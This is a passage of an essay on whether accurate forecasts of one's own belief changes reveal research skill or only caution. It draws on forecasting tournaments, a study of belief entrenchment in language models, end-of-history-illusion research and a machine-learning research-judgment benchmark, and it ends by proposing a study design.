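AI can now settle some formal questions very quickly. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. A complexity theorist who had written down her credence in the conjecture could have scored it that day, after years without an outcome.

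This could give the alignment researcher a trigger every week instead of every year. She could choose an assumption about how human judges err and ask an AI system whether it yields a debate guarantee for unstable arguments. If a proof arrived by Friday, she could score the probability she had given it and check whether she really moved to 60%. If neither a proof nor a counterexample arrived, the result would be harder to interpret, although she could learn more from a failed search as AI systems get better at finding proofs. Formal claims could also supply the real outcomes that temporal-difference learning needs.

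A proof can't show that its assumptions describe real people. The researcher would still have to decide whether human judges err in the way the theorem assumes, and whether developers can break a safety argument into stable pieces. Other conceptual questions, such as what good behavior in tests is evidence of, or what distinguishes an agent from a mechanism, have barely been formalized yet. An AI system could prove theorems from any definition of agency that researchers gave it, but the researchers would still have to decide which definition captures what they are worried about.

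## Whether accurate self-forecasts show research skill or only caution

Suppose the researcher has scored her self-forecasts for several years and done better than a colleague. She may be the better researcher, since people with good judgment should know which of their beliefs are likely to change. Or she may just change her mind less often. The closest evidence comes from event forecasters, language models, and people who predicted their own personalities.

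### The argument for skill

A good conceptual researcher should know how well supported each of her beliefs is. She may hold one belief about debate because she has checked a proof herself, and another because a colleague once mentioned it. She should also know what would overturn each one. She can then estimate how likely each belief is to change in the coming year, and by how much, so her self-forecasts should be accurate. If so, a mentor could use self-forecasts to find good researchers.

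Some evidence suggests that researchers know which of their judgments are firm. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals and state their confidence. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Among the revised ratings, those given with strong confidence agreed with another pair's ratings 68% of the time. Discussion and confidence both contributed to the rise, so it is unclear how much the researchers knew about their own reliability. A judgment that other people share might also change after a year of further thought.

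It is harder to know what would overturn a belief. The blogger who in 2023 listed predictable updates on AI soon changed their mind about biological weapons because of an objection that wasn't on the list. A skilled researcher may assess every known objection correctly and still be persuaded by one that nobody had thought of.

A researcher forecasting her own views also has to predict her circumstances. Her view of debate will depend on how much she reads, what other people publish, and whether another project distracts her. A mediocre researcher who knows his own habits very well could therefore forecast better than an excellent judge of arguments who knows little about how she will spend the year.

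People who forecast their own views well may not be good researchers, even if good researchers forecast well. Suppose a fifth of researchers are highly skilled, and 80% of them forecast their own views well. Suppose 40% of the others do too, mostly because their views hardly change. A good forecasting record would then raise the chance that someone is highly skilled from 20% to only 33%.

### The argument for caution

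A person who forecasts no change in her views and never changes them gets a perfect score. She can do this without lying if she chooses claims she made up her mind about long ago, skips the papers most likely to change her mind, and decides that each new argument is irrelevant.

A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honesty but doesn't make scores comparable between people whose views move by different amounts. Under the continuous ranked probability score, someone who forecasts honestly and correctly should expect a score equal to half the average distance between two random draws from her forecast distribution. If her credences will spread twice as widely as a colleague's, she should expect a score twice as bad, even if both know exactly how wide the spread will be.

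Measuring a researcher's improvement over a no-change forecast is fairer than measuring accuracy alone, because someone whose views never change can't improve on that forecast. But unchanged views aren't always a fault. A researcher who had already taken account of nearly everything relevant would have the same record as one who had ignored a year of good arguments.

### Four imagined researchers

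Four hypothetical researchers start by assigning a 40% probability to each of many unrelated claims. In fact 40% of the claims are true, but nobody will find out which until later.

The stubborn researcher forecasts no change and stays at 40% on every claim. The well-calibrated researcher makes the forecast from the debate example, with a 25% chance of ending at 20%, a 50% chance of ending at 40%, and a 25% chance of ending at 60%. Her credences move in those proportions, and for good reasons, so 20% of the claims she ends up putting at 20% are true, and likewise for those at 40% and 60%.

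The erratic researcher makes the same forecast and changes her credences just as often, but the changes are random. At each credence she ends up with, 40% of the claims are true. The following year she picks new credences at random again.

The inventive researcher also makes this forecast, and on four fifths of her claims she behaves like the well-calibrated researcher. On the remaining fifth, she discovers an argument that settles the claim and moves to 0% or 100%. These moves are always right, but she didn't predict them.

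| Researcher | Self-forecast score | Improvement over no-change forecast | Movement in first year | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty, two years | Brier score on the claims after first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 | None | 0 | Undefined | 0.24 |
| Erratic | 7.5 | 25% | 0.02 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Well calibrated | 7.5 | 25% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Inventive | 14.1 | 20% | 0.064 | 1 | 0.18 |

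Lower is better for both scores. The stubborn researcher has the best self-forecast score and the inventive one has the worst, although the inventive one ends the year closest to the truth.

Better self-knowledge would hardly improve the inventive researcher's raw score. By Popper's argument, she can't foresee what she will discover, but she might know from past years that she settles a fifth of her claims. If she put the right probabilities on 0% and 100%, her score would improve only from 14.1 to 13.4, and she would still be last. But her improvement over a no-change forecast would rise to 24%, almost level with the well-calibrated researcher's. Comparisons between researchers should therefore use this improvement and ignore the raw score.

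The improvement doesn't distinguish the erratic researcher from the well-calibrated one, because the erratic one has correctly forecast her own noise. The test for excess movement does distinguish them, but only from the second year. By then her credences are jumping between unrelated numbers, so her squared changes average 0.04 a year while her uncertainty stays the same.

Measures that use only the inventive researcher's credences cannot confirm that she is inventive. Suppose her discoveries were mistakes, and on a fifth of her claims she became certain at random, with a 40% chance of deciding the claim was true and a 60% chance of deciding it was false. Her self-forecast score, movement, and fall in uncertainty would all be the same. Only her Brier score on the claims would differ, at 0.27 instead of 0.18, and calculating it requires knowing which claims were true.

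### How accurate forecasters revise

Event forecasters do find out what was true. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analyzed a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament in which people made over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. The main analysis covers 515 forecasters who worked alone and could revise their probabilities whenever they liked. They averaged about two forecasts per question, and a typical revision was 20 percentage points.

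The study divided forecasters by whether they revised more or less often than the median forecaster, and by whether their average revision was above or below 19 points. It used half of the questions to sort them and the other half to measure their accuracy. Its Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% would score 0.5.

| Typical revisions | Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 |
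| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 |

Forecasters could also re-enter their existing forecast. Those who did this more often were slightly less accurate, after controlling for how often and how far they revised. So the best forecasters kept revising their forecasts, though cautiously.

People who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good, which left them less to correct. People who revised often started out no more accurate than anyone else but improved over time. Atanasov and colleagues link the size of revisions to how well people process information, and the frequency of revisions to how much information they take in. People who made small revisions tended to score higher on reasoning tests, while those who revised often tended to know more about politics, be more open-minded,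 and click on more news links.

Revising more cautiously across the board would have made the forecasters less accurate. When the study recalculated their final forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, the Brier scores rose by up to 4%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, but enlarging everyone's revisions would have improved scores by only around 0.3%, so on the whole the forecasters had judged the size of their revisions well. This supports the argument for skill, because it suggests that good forecasters know how far to trust their earlier views.

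However, the tournament didn't ask anyone to predict their own revisions, so we can't tell whether the accurate forecasters would have predicted theirs well or been as surprised by each one as everybody else.

The finding may also depend on the kind of question. In 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held, so a forecaster could become more accurate by lowering her estimate a little each week. On these questions, forecasters who made small revisions were clearly more accurate. On the rest, the link was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where news comes in a few highly informative steps, as in clinical drug trials. A conceptual question that depends on a proof is more like a drug trial than an election campaign. The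 debate claim also has no deadline, so the passing of time alone is no reason to lower an estimate a little each week.

### Revisions that follow from the starting point

The *Martingale Score* paper, by He, Qiu and colleagues, looks for a different fault, which is revising in favor of whatever one already believes. Its method is to collect many pairs of credences, before and after reasoning, and fit a straight line:

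revision = β₀ + β₁ × starting credence + error

The *Martingale Score* is the estimated slope, β₁. It should be close to zero for someone who obeys conservation of expected evidence, because the starting credence should not predict the direction of the revision. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a reasoner who starts at 90% would move eight percentage points further upward on average than one who starts at 10%.

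The paper tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, all now old models. The subjects were forecasting questions, opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people ask others to argue against them), and whether a conference should accept a paper given its abstract and reviews. Each model reasoned step by step under three instructions, which gave 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction. The slope was positive in 51 of them. The three exceptions were all in paper review, when the model was told to argue only for its existing belief.

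| Subject | Average slope with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
| Paper review | 0.086 |
| Opinions from r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 |

These slopes are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect could build up over a long argument. Telling a model to be critical of its own opinion made little difference overall. Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced the entrenchment.

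In forecasting, a larger slope went with worse accuracy. At a slope of zero the models were slightly more accurate than someone who always answers 50%, and at 0.04 they were worse. The paper did not find this link for paper review. It suggests that acceptance decisions are too noisy to measure accuracy against, and notes that when two committees at a 2021 conference judged the same papers independently, their decisions had a correlation of only 0.58. That explanation is plausible, but the link is still missing where a conceptual researcher would most need it. Of the three subjects, paper review is the closest to conceptual research, because the models had to weigh arguments about a paper's merits.

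The credences also came from a separate judge, usually GPT-4o, which read each model's reasoning and gave its own probability after every step. Two human evaluators mostly agreed with the judge (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72). But a reader of a one-sided argument may become more convinced than its writer, so the slope could partly measure how persuasive the text was.

The researcher could calculate her own slope, but it wouldn't tell her whether she is too cautious. The stubborn researcher's revisions are all zero, so her slope is zero. Someone who became five points more optimistic about every claim would also have a slope of zero, since that drift appears in β₀. The erratic researcher would have a slope of about −1 in her second year, because on average her high numbers fall and her low ones rise.

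Noise in the researcher's written credences could hide real entrenchment. Suppose her true credences have a standard deviation of 20 points across her claims, and the numbers she writes vary around them with a standard deviation of five points. When she happens to write too high a number, her next one will probably be lower. This alone would give her a slope of about −0.06, more than enough to cancel the average entrenchment found in forecasting. Even without noise, she would need nearly 400 independent claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.1, if her revisions vary as much as in the debate example.

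### Do people expect too little change?

If people generally underestimate how much they will change, a forecast of little change may be sincere but wrong. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the first study, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality test. Some then filled it in again as they would have done ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered over the previous one. Two further studies found the same for values and for preferences such as favorite food and best friend.

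Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memory and had not followed anyone over time. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by comparing their results with a separate survey that tested its participants' personalities twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of similarity where 1 means no change, the score was 0.52 for actual change in the survey, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. Remembered change closely matched actual change, while people predicted less change than actually occurred, although the two groups had taken different tests.

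The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a deeper problem, which Berreby describes on the website Big Think. A person can expect to change a good deal and still be right to answer "the same" to every specific question. Suppose each of five preferences independently has a 30% chance of changing. "The same" is the best answer for each one, but there is an 83% chance that at least one will change.

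The debate forecast has this property. Asked for a single number, the researcher would say 40%, which is no change, but her forecast implies that she will move by ten points on average. A psychologist who compared her single number with her later credences would conclude that she had underestimated change by ten points, even if her distribution was exactly right. However, Quoidbach and colleagues also asked another 1,163 people how much they would change "as a person", without asking for specifics, and again found that predicted change was smaller than remembered change. Ellenberg's objection doesn't explain that result, but the result relies on memory.

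Two later papers used the same American survey, which recorded people's life satisfaction three times over about 20 years, along with what they expected it to be in ten years. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, concluded that people expected too little. They pointed out that individuals can change a lot while the average stays the same, because some become more satisfied and others less.

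Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* with figures that show how both sides could reach their conclusions. On a scale from 0 to 10, people predicted an average change of 0.82 points in either direction, and the actual average was 0.97. But only 36% of individuals expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. On average, people also expected more improvement than they got.

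The gap between 0.82 and 0.97 matters less than it seems to, because each person gave a single prediction. A good single prediction leaves out fluctuations that nobody can foresee, so it should usually imply less change than happens. For the same reason, these figures can't show whether people would do badly if they gave full probability distributions.

The size of the illusion also varies. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they remembered, but Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* found that people underestimated change much more often for personality traits than for health, leisure or identity.

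None of these studies asked people to forecast their credence in a claim. The 2019 forecasting trial did, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand was probably overconfident in her forecasts, but she was one person who spent three minutes on each claim. Researchers can check themselves for the same overconfidence by counting how often their later credence falls outside their 80% range. If that happens with four claims in ten instead of about two, they expect too little change.

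### Predictions that change behavior

A self-forecast can also come true because someone made it. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), the psychologist Steven Sherman had callers ask people whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. Nearly half predicted that they would. When a caller later made the request, about 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not. The predictions were far too optimistic, but making them changed people's behavior enough to remove much of the error.

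This could happen with credences too, and it would improve a researcher's score without improving her judgment. If she forecasts that she will still be at 40%, she may feel committed to 40% and give less weight to anything that would move her. The effect could also be useful. Many people in Sherman's study overestimated their willingness to do the admirable thing, and predicting that they would do it made them more likely to agree to it. A researcher who thinks it admirable to change her mind might forecast a wide range, and then read the other side more carefully because she had said she might be persuaded.

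Sherman studied decisions about what to do, which are easier to control than beliefs. A person can agree to collect money, but she can't simply decide to find an argument convincing. But she can decide what to read, and when several numbers feel about right, she can choose which one to write down.

### Research judgment where experiments give answers

In machine learning, one can measure a researcher's judgment by what her experiments achieve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave human experts and AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote the code, which kept programming ability from affecting the score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

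The measure is how quickly someone reaches a given result. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counts as twice as good. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 when compared, on each problem, with the best of at least two experts from a pool of 24. A researcher would gain nothing on this measure by never changing her plan, because she gets credit only for better results.

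Jaffe and Sherburn also tested something close to self-forecasting by asking models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the earlier results from the same attempt. One baseline was a no-change forecast, which predicted the same score as last time. Its error was 0.608, where 1 would mean missing by as much as scores in that attempt typically changed. After running 24 experiments nine times each, they estimated that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error is about halfway between these two figures.

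Self-forecasts could use the same scale. The no-change forecast gives the upper figure, and the differences between the researcher's answers a few days apart give an estimate of the lower one. Her skill would be the share of the gap between the two figures that she closes. A stubborn researcher with steady answers would have no gap to close, so she would get no score rather than a perfect score.

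Newer models were better both at predicting results and at choosing experiments, but they are better at most things, so this is only weak evidence that prediction helps research. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments provides a more direct hint. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment, much as a self-forecaster writes triggers. It used computing 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, but the uncertainty range is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, which could explain any improvement there was.

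TasteVal measures judgment in conditions that conceptual researchers don't have. Scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so the benchmark can't show who would pick a problem worth solving. It also provides no evidence about inventive researchers. An AI classifier sorted the submissions by originality and found none, from models or experts, with a structural component new to the literature. In machine learning, at least, it is possible to do well on a test of research judgment without discovering anything unforeseen.

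### A study that would test the link

The easiest test would add one question to an ordinary forecasting tournament. When forecasters give a probability, they would also give a distribution for what it will be in a month. Half of the questions in Atanasov and colleagues' tournament lasted less than 81 days, so a single season could show whether people who predict their own revisions well are also more accurate about events. Researchers would measure self-forecasting on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other, so that luck on a particular question couldn't create a correlation between the two.

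A study of conceptual research needs claims that will be settled fairly soon. Mathematicians and complexity theorists may be better subjects than alignment researchers, because AI systems are now settling well-known conjectures within months. Each participant could record her credence in 30 open conjectures, forecast how it will change, and record it again a month later and after any proof or refutation. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between self-forecasting skill and accuracy about the conjectures, the study would need about 85 participants if the correlation is 0.3 and 194 if it is 0.2. The actual numbers should be higher, because 30 conjectures per participant would give a noisy measure of skill.

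A random half of the participants should report their credences without making self-forecasts. If the two groups' credences change by different amounts, forecasting has changed what people believe, as it changed what Sherman's participants did. Everyone should also answer some questions twice within a few days, to measure the noise in their credences.

The main analysis should compare participants whose initial credences were equally accurate and who revised them by similar amounts. If those who predicted their own revisions better still end up with more accurate credences, self-forecasts measure something about research skill. If that advantage disappears after controlling for the size of the revisions, scoring self-forecasts mostly rewarded people for changing their views little.

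Researchers would still need to show that the result carries over to alignment, where most claims won't be settled. Experienced colleagues would have to judge the participants' work instead. Baig and colleagues' results suggest that these judges should discuss their disagreements before giving final ratings, because their separate first impressions would barely agree.
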